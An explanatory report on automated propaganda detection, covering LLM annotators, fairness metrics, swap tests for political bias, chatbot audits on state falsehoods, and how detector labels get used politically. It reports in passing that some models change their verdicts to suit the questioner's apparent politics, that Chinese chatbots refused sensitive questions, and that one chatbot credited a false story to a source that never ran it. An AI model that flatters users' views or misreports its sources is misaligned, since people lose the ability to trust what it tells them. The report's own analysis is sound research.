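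Annotators agree more on easier questions. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three people who labelled tweets agreed moderately on broad categories of propaganda and less on specific techniques. The ten annotators in *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024) judged whole posts, and their average kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) was 0.70 for propaganda. In Jose and colleagues' check of QProp, kappa rose from about 0.6 to about 0.85 after the annotators discussed their disagreements. But high agreement only shows that a team applies a standard consistently, and annotators who all voted for the same party might agree almost perfectly.

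There is some evidence that annotators' politics affect their labels. The Corpus researchers first tried crowd workers, and observed that the average annotator couldn't set aside her own views and was unlikely to call a clearly propagandistic text propaganda if she agreed with it. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence. To address the problem, they hired professional annotators from A Data Pro, a company based in Sofia, and asked about specific techniques instead of propaganda in general. Both changes probably help. People in Bulgaria may care less about American party politics, although they may also miss hints that an American would catch. But the researchers don't report the annotators' politics or compare left-wing with right-wing annotators on the same articles, so the Corpus can't show whether professionals are better at setting their views aside.

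### Instructions to a language model

Telling a language model to be impartial may not solve this problem. *Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) told each model that it was an annotator for "a neutral corporation" and impartial towards left, right and centre. The study didn't test for political bias, so it isn't clear whether these instructions had any effect. Other researchers have measured political slants in language models.

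They did measure how well the models matched human labels. They took 200 sentences from the Techniques Corpus and 200 from posts on X by journalists at politically biased outlets. Human labellers had marked half of each set as propaganda. They tested six models, all since superseded, including GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek's R1. On the news sentences, the models flagged 90% to 97% of those labelled propaganda, but only 63% to 70% of the sentences they flagged had that label.

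Precision would be lower still on real articles, because half of the test sentences were propaganda. In the Corpus's own test articles, only about 24 sentences in 100 contain propaganda. GPT-4o caught 94% of the propaganda sentences and wrongly flagged 45% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 57 of every 100 sentences in these articles, 34 of them wrongly. In an ordinary newspaper article, which contains less propaganda, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

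The GPT models' wrong flags were most often for loaded language, followed by name calling and doubt, and they also wrongly flagged punchy posts on X as slogans. The open models had more trouble with causal oversimplification and exaggeration. One model flagged a sentence about a firearms expert who questioned the official account of a shooting, citing appeal to authority and doubt. Another flagged a notice offering readers free updates from Freedom Outpost because "freedom" has a strong positive connotation. Flagging a routine notice because of the outlet's name is close to labelling by outlet, even though the model was supposed to judge only the text. Sharma and colleagues think some of the models' other disagreements with the human labels are defensible readings that those labels had ruled out.

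GPT-4o did better on the X posts when it was given human labels. Its F1 score was 0.76 alone, 0.79 with labels from one person and another model, and 0.84 with labels from two people. The researchers tested this only on the X posts, and the human labels for those posts apparently also went into the answers used for scoring. If so, the real gain is probably smaller, because the model had already seen some of the information used to score it. Letting the models read each other's labels didn't produce better results than the best single model.

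The definitions in the instructions matter as much as any call for neutrality. In the Corpus, appeal to authority means treating a claim as true because an expert supports it, "without any other supporting evidence". *Limitations of Large Language Models in Propaganda Detection Task* (Szwoch, Staszkow and colleagues, 2024) used a shorter definition without that condition. Its example was a statement by the World Health Organisation that a new medicine is the most effective treatment for a disease. Under that definition, much ordinary health reporting and most reporting on climate science count as propaganda. A party that distrusts official experts would be flagged for appeal to authority less often than one that quotes them.

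The same researchers used a GPT-4 model to look for propaganda in Polish news, and an annotator rejected 26 of 100 flagged passages. The model had mistaken "I appeal to the government" for an appeal to authority, and had marked a passage as flag-waving because it contained flag emojis. In their tests on English articles, repeated runs with the same instructions gave different results, even on the setting meant to minimise variation. If an outlet complains about a flag, the next run may therefore not reproduce it.

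### Thresholds and lists of sources

Most classifiers produce a score, and designers have to decide what score counts as propaganda, which means judging whether it is worse to flag an article wrongly or to miss propaganda. *Tanbih* (2019) describes a detector trained on QProp that converts its score into a label for how likely propaganda is: "very unlikely" below 0.2, "somehow" from 0.4 to 0.6, and "very likely" from 0.8. Jose and colleagues set the threshold for their technique detector at 0.90 to avoid false positives.

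The choice of threshold can also affect whether a detector looks fair. Suppose a tabloid and a broadsheet each publish 100 articles, and each has five that score above 0.9. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the tabloid has 40 articles and the broadsheet ten. A threshold of 0.9 flags five articles from each newspaper, while a threshold of 0.6 flags 45 from the tabloid and 15 from the broadsheet. If the tabloid is conservative and the broadsheet liberal, the tabloid's readers will see a political bias at the lower threshold but not at the higher one, although the classifier is the same.

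A given score also doesn't mean the same thing in every detector. About 11% of the articles in QProp are labelled propaganda, compared with 57% of those that Jose and colleagues used to train their article-level detector. A classifier trained on mostly propagandistic articles tends to give higher scores, so a threshold can't simply be copied from one tool to another.

A list of sources can limit which outlets a detector scores. Proppy monitored 56 outlets, so no other outlet could get a bad score. A developer can also exempt trusted outlets from flags, or tell a language model to ignore certain sources, as somebody at xAI did with Grok. The most common use of a list, and probably the least visible, is to label training data. If Media Bias/Fact Check had stopped classing Freedom Outpost as propaganda, 1,638 articles in QProp, or 29% of its propaganda class, would have been relabelled as non-propaganda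 even though their text was the same.

It matters who makes the list. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues describe the people behind Media Bias/Fact Check as volunteers, while Da San Martino and colleagues call them professional journalists. PPN depends partly on Viginum, a French government agency. Viginum may well be right about the five websites, but a detector trained on its list learns a state's view of foreign propaganda. A government with a worse record could supply such a list too.

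### Why an F1 of 0.98 doesn't show neutrality

Jose and colleagues also trained a detector that judges whole articles, and it reached an F1 of 0.98. They took more care over their labels than most, replacing QProp's inherited labels with their own. But they drew most of their propaganda and most of their clean articles from different collections, which made the test easier than it looks. The Techniques Corpus supplied 350 of the 485 propaganda articles, and QProp supplied 346 of the 359 clean ones. A program that only identified which collection an article came from, perhaps by its formatting, and labelled everything from the Corpus as propaganda would be right about 696 of the 844 articles, or 82%.

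The detector did better than that, so it must have learned something else as well. It can't have relied only on the outlet either, because at least 96 of the clean articles came from QProp's propaganda outlets. But the team also removed the articles on which its annotators still disagreed after discussion. These made up only 19 of the 500 articles in the sample, but they are the ones where an annotator's politics would be most likely to matter.

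Jose and colleagues then compared the detector with human judgement on 200 new articles, and the two agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.86 and 0.97. However, the three judges had also relabelled QProp, so any slant they shared would have raised the agreement. A language model wrote the articles and was instructed to make each one either neutral or extreme and one-sided, so the test left out most of the difficult cases in between.

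A detector could get a perfect score on this kind of data and still be politically slanted. In QProp, for example, all the propaganda comes from right-wing and libertarian outlets, so a detector that made no mistakes on their articles and never flagged anything else would have a perfect F1. To find the slant, a tester would need to have propaganda and clean articles from both sides and to count the mistakes on each side separately.

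## Are AI models politically biased when they judge news, and how could anyone tell?

Language models judge the same words differently depending on who supposedly wrote them. It is much less certain whether their verdicts on news favour the left or the right. Flagging one side more than the other, which critics often point out, does not by itself show that a detector is politically biased.

### Two camps and one detector

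Suppose two political camps each publish 1,000 articles. Camp A uses appeal to fear in 300 of them and camp B in 150. For both camps, a detector catches 80% of the articles that use the technique and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that use the technique | 300 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 70 | 85 |
| All flags | 310 | 205 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 59% |

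The detector flags camp A's articles one and a half times as often as camp B's, but 41% of its flags on camp B's articles are wrong, compared with 23% for camp A. Each camp therefore has an accurate complaint about the detector.

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have names for these standards. Demographic parity means flagging the same share of each camp's articles. This detector fails that standard because it flags 31% of one camp's articles and 20.5% of the other's. Equalised odds means catching the same share of true cases in each camp and wrongly flagging the same share of clean articles, which the detector does exactly. Predictive parity means that a flag is equally likely to be right for either camp, which the detector also fails to achieve.

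The designer can't fix this by treating the camps more equally. If r is the share of a camp's articles that use the technique, then for that camp:

precision = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.1(1 − r))

The detector has the same error rates for both camps, but its precision differs because 30% of one camp's articles use the technique, compared with 15% of the other's. Precision would be equal only if the camps used the technique equally often or the detector never flagged a clean article.

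Making the detector meet one of the other standards would make its error rates differ between the camps. To raise camp B's precision to 77% while still catching its 120 true cases, the designer would have to cut its wrong flags from 85 to 35. The detector would then wrongly flag 4% of camp B's clean articles and 10% of camp A's. To equalise the number of flags, she could drop 105 of camp A's at random, but the detector would then catch only about 53% of camp A's true cases, compared with 80% of camp B's.

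The most important standard probably depends on how people use the flags. Predictive parity matters to a reader who sees a highlighted passage and wants to know whether to trust the flag. If a platform hides flagged articles, an honest publisher will care more about how often the detector flags clean ones, which equalised odds covers.

All of this assumes that everyone agrees which articles use the technique. Anyone can check demographic parity by counting flags, but without agreed labels nobody can tell whether a gap is unfair, and the other two standards can't be calculated. Suppose 100 of the 300 camp A articles that annotators labelled as fear-mongering were ordinary warnings. The detector learned from those annotators, so it flags 80 of the 100. Camp A then has 800 clean articles, of which the detector wrongly flags 150, or 19%. That is nearly twice camp B's rate, yet by the annotators'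 labels the detector still meets the equalised odds standard.

### Neutral rules and unequal penalties

Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 US election raised the same problem. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, summarises a *Nature* study of 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

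That alone doesn't show bias, because the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. A rule against spreading misinformation would have affected that group more even if Twitter had applied it equally to everyone.

The difference might only reflect the politics of the people who decided which sites were low-quality. The team had asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate 60 news sites, and fact-checkers may lean liberal. So the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and found much the same gap. This is a good but incomplete answer to the objection that liberal experts produced the result. A balanced panel cancels out partisanship only if both halves are about equally partisan, and ordinary people may also mark down a site just because they haven't heard of it.

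The ratings also covered whole sites, so they have the weakness of all outlet labels. But the team's main claim is only that unequal suspensions aren't evidence of bias at Twitter. As Mosleh reports, the analysis doesn't rule out such bias. David Rand of MIT, one of the five, said the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of expert ratings. Users of X write these notes to correct posts, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% of the proposed notes in their data were on posts by Republicans and 40% on posts by Democrats.

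Proposed notes are weak evidence because partisans like to correct their opponents. For example, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 were rated "helpful". But among the 19,569 notes rated helpful, the share on Republicans' posts rose to 70%, 2.3 times the Democratic share. That rating requires agreement across camps, so it should have narrowed the gap if partisan note-writers had caused it. More posting by Republicans doesn't explain the gap either, since a random sample of posts contained more by Democrats.

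The size of the gap depends on how the researchers worked out each user's party. The ratio was 1.7 when they used only one of their two main methods and 2.1 when they used only the other. The raters may also share assumptions that people outside the programme don't, and their agreement with each other wouldn't reveal that.

Neither study is about propaganda techniques. Whether a post uses loaded language doesn't determine whether it contains a false claim that needs correcting. So a developer whose detector flags mostly conservative newspapers can't cite these findings as proof that the detector is right.

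### Changing the name and keeping the text

A swap test can check for political bias without anyone having to agree on whether a text is propaganda. The tester gives a model a text and records the verdict, then changes only the party, country or named author and runs it again. If the verdict changes by more than it does between identical runs, the swapped name must have caused the difference.

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an Austrian experiment on human coders. They took 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." They gave each statement to the models five times, once without a party and once under the name of each of four parties. The models had to classify it as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo,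 GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, all since superseded.

By a cautious estimate, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 14 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17 points more likely. Only those two parties' names had affected the human coders' labels, but the models' labels also shifted when the centre-left Social Democrats or the centre-right People's Party were named. The effects were also larger for the models. In the analysis closest to the one used for the human coders, naming the Greens made a positive label 22 points more likely from people and 46 points more likely from models.

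This isn't obviously a mistake. "A modern and objective immigration policy" probably does mean something different to the Freedom Party than to the Greens, and a coder who takes that into account may be reading the phrase well. A swap test shows that the verdict depends on the name, but someone still has to decide whether it should. For technique labels, it fairly clearly shouldn't, because a slogan is the same technique whoever uses it. But if the developer defines propaganda by its source or intent, the author's identity is relevant evidence.

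Germani and Spitale ran the largest swap test here. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 topics. Every model then rated all 4,800 statements under ten conditions: with no author, and attributed to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, and to each of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

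The Chinese author also affected models other than DeepSeek on international politics. Grok 2's agreement fell by 14% and o3-mini's by just under 3%. Mistral's drop of 4.5% was not statistically significant.

DeepSeek seems to have penalised a mismatch between author and opinion rather than Chinese authors in general. In one case, it rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. On the war in Gaza, it agreed about 1% more when the author was Chinese. A detector with this habit could be especially hard on dissidents, because it might treat a Chinese critic of Beijing as more suspicious than a French one who wrote the same article.

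The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that, when no author was named, the four models agreed with each other's statements so often that Spitale concluded there is "no LLM war of ideologies". That may be too reassuring, because the models were rating statements that they or similar models had written, which are probably milder than a newspaper editorial. Even with these statements, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2 on Taiwan was only 56% when no author was named, compared with 92% for its own statements.

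The University of Zurich suggests running each evaluation with and without naming the source, which takes little extra work and would suit a propaganda detector. Even when the source isn't named, though, a model may recognise an outlet from its style or from the people it criticises.

Swapping names inside an article is harder because it can make a true headline false, as when "Outrage as Donald Trump suggests injecting disinfectant to kill virus" becomes "Outrage as Joe Biden suggests…". A model that flags the second version more readily may be reacting to the falsehood rather than the politician. Testers therefore need to use invented events, or accusations that would be about equally believable against either party.

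A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how often models' answers to survey questions were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. The researchers introduced the questioner in different ways, ranging from an open Democrat through an academic to an open Republican. As the questioner became more Republican, every model's answers moved towards Republicans' views, with at most small exceptions.

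Answers to a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation were far from the models' default, while answers to a researcher from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, were close to those given to an academic. The proposed explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give people the answers they seem to want. If a model responds as though anyone testing it is probably a liberal academic, part of the "left-wing bias" in such tests comes from that default. Sycophancy also means that an assistant with information about its users' politics might give two people different verdicts on the same article.

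### Models reading real news

Swap tests mostly use short statements, so they don't show how a model handles a newspaper. Researchers have also tested models on newspapers, usually by asking about political bias rather than propaganda. By 2023, Feng and colleagues had found that language models have political leanings which reinforce polarisation. Models have changed so much since then that this finding is now mainly of historical interest.

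Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models label 12,000 articles as left, centre or right, and compared the answers with labels from AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news. The articles were split equally among the three labels, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, matching 48% of the AllSides labels, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5%. Grok 4 matched 43%, and Ministral 3, a small open model, did no better than guessing.

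The commercial models put too many articles in the centre. A detector that did this would miss slanted articles and reassure their readers, even though it may look impartial. It could also favour one side if it labelled that side's articles as centrist by mistake more often than the other's. The overall scores don't show whether the models did this.

Kennedy and colleagues also asked the models to summarise articles from a left-wing or right-wing perspective, and had Gemini 3 Pro judge the results. Gemini labelled 89% of GPT-5's left-wing summaries as left, but only about 61% of its right-wing summaries as right. For Grok 4 the figures were 95% and 83%. Perhaps the models write weaker right-wing summaries, or Gemini is less likely to recognise right-wing writing. Gemini's labels for the news articles agreed only weakly with those from AllSides (a kappa of about 0.21), so it is an unreliable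 judge of other models' politics.

People agree with each other more than this, even on a bitter subject. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labelled some 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine as "biased against Israel", "biased against Palestine", "unbiased" or one of four other labels. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.65 to 0.68. GPT-5 and the other models reached at most 0.34 against the human labels when given no definitions. Adding definitions improved the match, so some of the gap came from the models not knowing what the researchers meant by the labels.

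The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. The models relied too much on whether words sounded positive or negative, and they struggled to distinguish quoted speech from the writer's own view. If a newspaper quotes a minister who calls protesters animals, a model may attribute the insult to the newspaper. A detector that makes this mistake would flag outlets that quote extreme politicians, including those that quote them to expose them.

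Different models can also rate the same newspaper's politics differently. For *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), Chandra, Chen and colleagues collected about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles from 2020 to 2024 that matched keywords for the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They ran the articles through Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and an older kind of classifier based on a model called BERT. DeepSeek consistently placed the coverage on the left, while the other two placed it closer to the centre. The researchers also found a shift to the left after the wars began, and larger swings in the Guardian's coverage of Israel and Hamas than in the coverage of Ukraine.

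Chandra and colleagues think the disagreement reflects the models' underlying worldviews, but it could have a simpler cause. They deliberately gave Gemini and DeepSeek no definition of left, right or centre, and it isn't clear what a left-wing report on the war in Ukraine would be, so each model may have answered a slightly different question. Without agreed labels, we can't tell which model was right. But a reader who used only one of them wouldn't know that another would have placed the BBC elsewhere.

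Models do much better when they can rely on an outlet's reputation. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, gave five older models only the names of news outlets. Three of the five matched the left, centre or right labels from Media Bias/Fact Check about 87% of the time, compared with the 48% Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored by reading articles, although the labels and the task were different. The models probably learned the reputations from their training text, perhaps including Media Bias/Fact Check's own ratings, so the match doesn't independently confirm that the ratings are fair.

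Judging whether outlets were factual was harder. Given only an outlet's name, the same five models were right between 34% and 57% of the time, and always answering "high" would have scored 57%. Mujahid and colleagues reached 81% by asking many specific questions and training a classifier on the answers. They also found that performance was better for popular and American outlets. A small foreign newspaper may therefore be judged less accurately than the *New York Times*, and its readers are less likely to have the means to dispute the verdict.

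Given these results, it is risky to show a propaganda detector the outlet's name. The model may reproduce the outlet's reputation more reliably than it can assess the article, in which case its verdict on a particular text would mostly repeat what people already say about the publisher.

*Analysis of Propaganda in Tweets From Politically Biased Sources* (Sharma, Shokri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset that comes close to what is needed to test propaganda detection for political slant. The dataset, JMBX (Journalist Media Bias on X), has 1,874 posts from autumn 2022, with human labels for propaganda techniques. The posts come from ten outlets that AllSides placed across the political range, from MSNBC and the *New Yorker* on the left to Breitbart and the *Daily Wire* on the right.

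Posts from both ends of the range contained more propaganda than those from the centre, which fits the common belief that partisans use stronger language. However, the comparison with the centre is unreliable because the left and right posts came from individual journalists, while the centre posts came from the official accounts of Reuters and Forbes, which mostly publish headlines. The centre was also the only source of posts with a neutral tone. Comparing strongly partisan outlets with mildly partisan ones avoids both problems.

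The researchers tested eight OpenAI and Google models from 2023 and 2024 on 200 of the posts. GPT-4 had the highest F1 score, 0.69, when it was given definitions of the techniques. These scores cover all 200 posts together, so they don't show whether the models wrongly flagged more posts from the left or the right. Scoring each of the five political categories separately wouldn't help much, because only 100 of the posts were free of propaganda. That leaves about 20 per category, so two or three chance errors could look like a bias. Someone could run the two-camp calculation on the whole of JMBX, with several hundred posts from each side.

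### The laboratories' own tests

AI companies have a commercial reason to show that their models are fair to both sides. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published assessments of political bias for its models since February 2025. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them, and measures whether the model treats them alike. This is a kind of swap test in which the tester swaps the political side of the request.

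An automated version of the test has 1,350 pairs. According to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Anthropic has published its method so that others can repeat the test.

Claude graded the answers, so it may have favoured its own style. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. So "even-handed" needs a definition, and a model's score depends partly on the grader.

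Anthropic's June 2026 documentation for one model still included a section on political bias and even-handedness. But tests like this measure how a model helps people with political requests. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still find more propaganda in one side's newspapers. A more direct test would give the model pairs of equally heated editorials arguing for opposite policies and count how often it flagged each side's as propaganda. People, preferably from both camps, would have to judge whether the editorials were equally heated.

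The newest models in the studies of real news, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have also been replaced by newer ones. Their scores are a reason to test current models, but they don't show how current models would perform.

### Resisting false stories from foreign states

Some recent tests with "propaganda" in the title don't measure political bias in how AI models judge news. For example, in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would repeat false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

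NewsGuard supplied 15 stories that had appeared since December 2025, with a fact-check of each. The researchers wrote two questions for every story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

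On average, the chatbots debunked the false story roughly three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim about the monastery. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse the claim or its source correctly somewhere, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that met only some of these conditions counted as "muddled", which NPR treated as a kind of failure.

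Google objected that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The objection is partly fair, but a warning can come too late in an answer to help. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, credited it to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that the story had no official confirmation.

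NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. Chatbots were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a false story completely unchallenged, while the AI summaries above those results were more likely to. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones, which suggests that at least some of the failures came from what it found on the web rather than from political sympathy.

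Both the model's maker and the question's language matter in such tests. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer questions on subjects sensitive in Beijing. A refusal leaves the user uninformed, but it is a different fault from repeating the falsehood.

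Another NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The tools had different sources to draw on in each language. A propaganda detector that searches the web could have the same weakness, so it would need testing in every language it covers.

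These tests are useful to people worried that a foreign government will feed lies to chatbots, but much less useful for deciding whether a model is politically neutral. NewsGuard, which has faced accusations of political bias, chose the stories and wrote the fact-checks used to grade the chatbots' answers. All 15 stories in the NPR test came from governments hostile to the United States or from their allies. A chatbot that believed every statement by Western governments could have got full marks.

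Each of those stories also centred on a false claim, such as one about who shelled the monastery, but most political arguments about propaganda in the news don't. The invented state-media report on the dam, for example, was accurate but left out the villagers whom soldiers had driven away. A chatbot asked whether the dam would supply 400,000 homes could correctly answer yes and pass the test without mentioning the villagers.

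## How do propaganda labels become political weapons?

Suppose the government in the country with the dam pays for a propaganda detector, has a say in its definitions, and asks the developer to count "attacks on public institutions in emotive language" as propaganda. The detector then flags 60 of the last 200 articles published by the opposition newspaper that called ministers thieves. An advertising agency that buys a list of propagandistic outlets drops the newspaper, and a platform shows its articles to fewer people. By election day the newspaper can't pay its printer, although the government hasn't banned anything.

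A propaganda label can become a political weapon in four steps. Someone controls the definition, a detector issues the label, businesses act on it, and the labelled newspaper loses money and readers. Until someone with money or power acts on the label, it is just an opinion that readers can ignore. The government can say it only defined a word, the developer that it only measured articles, and the businesses that they only bought a service. An AI company could join in by using the same labels to train a chatbot or choose its sources.

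### What automation adds

About 100 people would need a year to label 200,000 articles by hand at the pace of the annotators who marked the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. Software can score an article within seconds of publication, before most readers have seen it.

One setting can also change many verdicts. Suppose a platform runs a detector on 10 million posts a day, and 2% of them score between 0.6 and 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 would flag another 200,000 posts a day. Only one employee needs to know about the change, whereas an official who wanted 100 human annotators to be harder on one party would have to tell them, and one of them might refuse or call a journalist.

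A score of 0.83 also looks more like a measurement than an editor's opinion does, although it depends on definitions and labels that people chose. The advertising agency can tell the newspaper that the software decided, so the newspaper has nobody to argue with.

Most of the well-documented fights over such labels are precedents in which people made the judgements. The main exception comes from China.

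### Two precedents with human judges

EUvsDisinfo is a website where the EU's diplomatic service lists examples of pro-Kremlin disinformation. In early 2018 its list included articles from three Dutch outlets: the blog GeenStijl, the news site The Post Online and the regional newspaper De Gelderlander. The outlets took legal action, and the lower house of the Dutch parliament called for the website to be shut down. In March EUvsDisinfo withdrew the entries, and the outlets dropped their case.

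This looks more like carelessness than a plot, since the EU had no obvious reason to punish a regional newspaper. But the label came from a public body, and the outlets needed lawyers and politicians to get rid of it, while a small foreign website might have had neither.

Twitter's label on the public broadcaster NPR is harder to explain as carelessness. In April 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter marked NPR as "US state-affiliated media", the label it also used for Russian and Chinese state outlets. Its guidelines had named NPR as an outlet that did not qualify, because it had editorial independence, but Twitter deleted that example. NPR said that less than 1% of its annual budget came directly from the federal government. Musk conceded to an NPR reporter that the label might not be accurate. Twitter then changed it to "government-funded media", but NPR still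 stopped posting on the platform.

Twitter's policy was not to recommend or amplify state-affiliated accounts, so the label could have reduced NPR's reach. The measurable damage was small. NPR lost about one percentage point of its web traffic by leaving Twitter, according to a later article in Nieman Reports. Twitter then removed such labels from every outlet, including the Russian and Chinese ones, so readers also lost the accurate warnings.

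### A language model that looks for political speech

In March 2025 the technology site TechCrunch described a dataset in *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*. A security researcher had found it in an unsecured database on a server of the Chinese company Baidu. The dataset held about 133,000 pieces of text, with instructions for an unnamed language model to pick out politically, socially or militarily sensitive content. The most recent entries dated from December 2024.

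The instructions gave the highest priority to topics that might cause unrest, such as pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes. They also covered political satire and anything about Taiwanese politics. One text was a complaint about police officers who extorted local business owners. Another used an old Chinese idiom, "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which can suggest that a regime's supporters will desert it.

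A list of banned keywords would miss an idiom that alludes to an official without using a name or a forbidden word, but a language model can recognise the allusion. Software that can detect an appeal to fear in text that never uses the word "fear" can also detect implied dissent. To repurpose it, the operator mostly has to change the definitions of what it looks for.

The dataset's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term that experts associate with government censorship and propaganda. TechCrunch couldn't establish who built it. The leak is strong evidence that somebody was preparing a language model for political censorship, but it doesn't show how many posts, if any, a censor removed because the model flagged them.

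### NewsGuard and the people who use its ratings

In the American dispute over NewsGuard, people have made the judgements at every step so far, though AI companies may come to rely on those judgements. According to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), analysts with journalistic training rate news sites on nine criteria, and the company publishes their reasons with the outlet's comments. It sells the ratings to individual subscribers and to advertisers.

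Advertisers buy lists of sites to avoid because software places most online adverts, and the average campaign placed this way runs on 44,000 websites, too many for the advertiser's staff to read. NewsGuard's favourite example is the insurer Geico, which one year unintentionally became the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a Russian government site. Such lists are useful, but they also give whoever compiles them influence over the income of thousands of publishers.

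In February 2023 NewsGuard began offering its data to AI companies. The most detailed conservative criticism of this is *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, which the Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published in June 2026. In it, Aaron Sibarium compared the scores, out of 100, that NewsGuard gave to Chinese and American outlets.

| Outlet | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free Beacon | American, conservative | 80 |
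| Daily Wire | American, conservative | 49.5 |
| China Daily | Chinese, state-owned | 44.5 |
| China Global Television Network | Chinese, state-run | 44.5 |
| One America News Network | American, conservative | 22.5 |
| Newsmax | American, conservative | 20 |
| The Federalist | American, conservative | 17.5 |

Sibarium argues that an AI model trained on these scores would trust Chinese propaganda more than many American sources. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, confirmed that Newsmax scored below a Chinese state outlet, but said that AI companies do not license NewsGuard's ratings of American news sites. He said the only product they had used covered Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, although they would be welcome to buy the rest. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they don't train models on NewsGuard's data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't reply.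 So the article describes something that could happen but doesn't show that it has.

AI systems may also pick up the ratings without licensing them, since a chatbot that searches the web can find an outlet's rating on any page that mentions it. The Daily Wire, which has a low NewsGuard score, complained that Grok cites NewsGuard when users ask whether it can be trusted.

### Why a state newspaper can outscore Newsmax

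NewsGuard scores China Daily 24.5 points higher than Newsmax, mostly because China Daily passes a 22-point criterion that Newsmax fails. A site fails, and loses all 22 points, if NewsGuard decides that it publishes enough false or egregiously misleading content to put visitors at risk of being significantly misled.

Skibinski told the Free Beacon that NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that some false claims may go unidentified because China controls information, but he thought this was better than guessing. NewsGuard also warns that China Daily generally fails to meet basic standards of accuracy, and criticises the paper's denials of human rights abuses against the Uyghurs.

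The invented report on the dam would also pass such a test, and a state can lock up anyone who could disprove its other claims. The ratings therefore don't rank outlets by how propagandistic they are, and a developer who used them as labels for a propaganda detector would be training it on a measure of something else.

Some of the judgements are also politically contested. NewsGuard counted an interview about Renée Good, whom an immigration agent killed in Minneapolis, as one of Newsmax's inaccuracies. A safety consultant had concluded from video that she was accelerating directly towards an agent, which contradicted analyses by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Skibinski considered the claim false, but many of Newsmax's readers would think NewsGuard was siding with two newspapers they distrust.

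NewsGuard can make mistakes too. It used to say in its entry on the Free Beacon that the site had occasionally published false information. It gave one example, an article about voter registration and medical records software. Sibarium produced web pages that supported the article, and NewsGuard removed the example without admitting an error. The example hadn't affected the site's score.

### Is NewsGuard biased?

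Both sides argue mainly from examples they have picked. The Free Beacon points to NewsGuard's low scores for conservative sites, and found that 20 of the company's executives and advisers had given money to Democrats and six to Republicans. It also mentions several studies in which left-leaning outlets scored higher on average.

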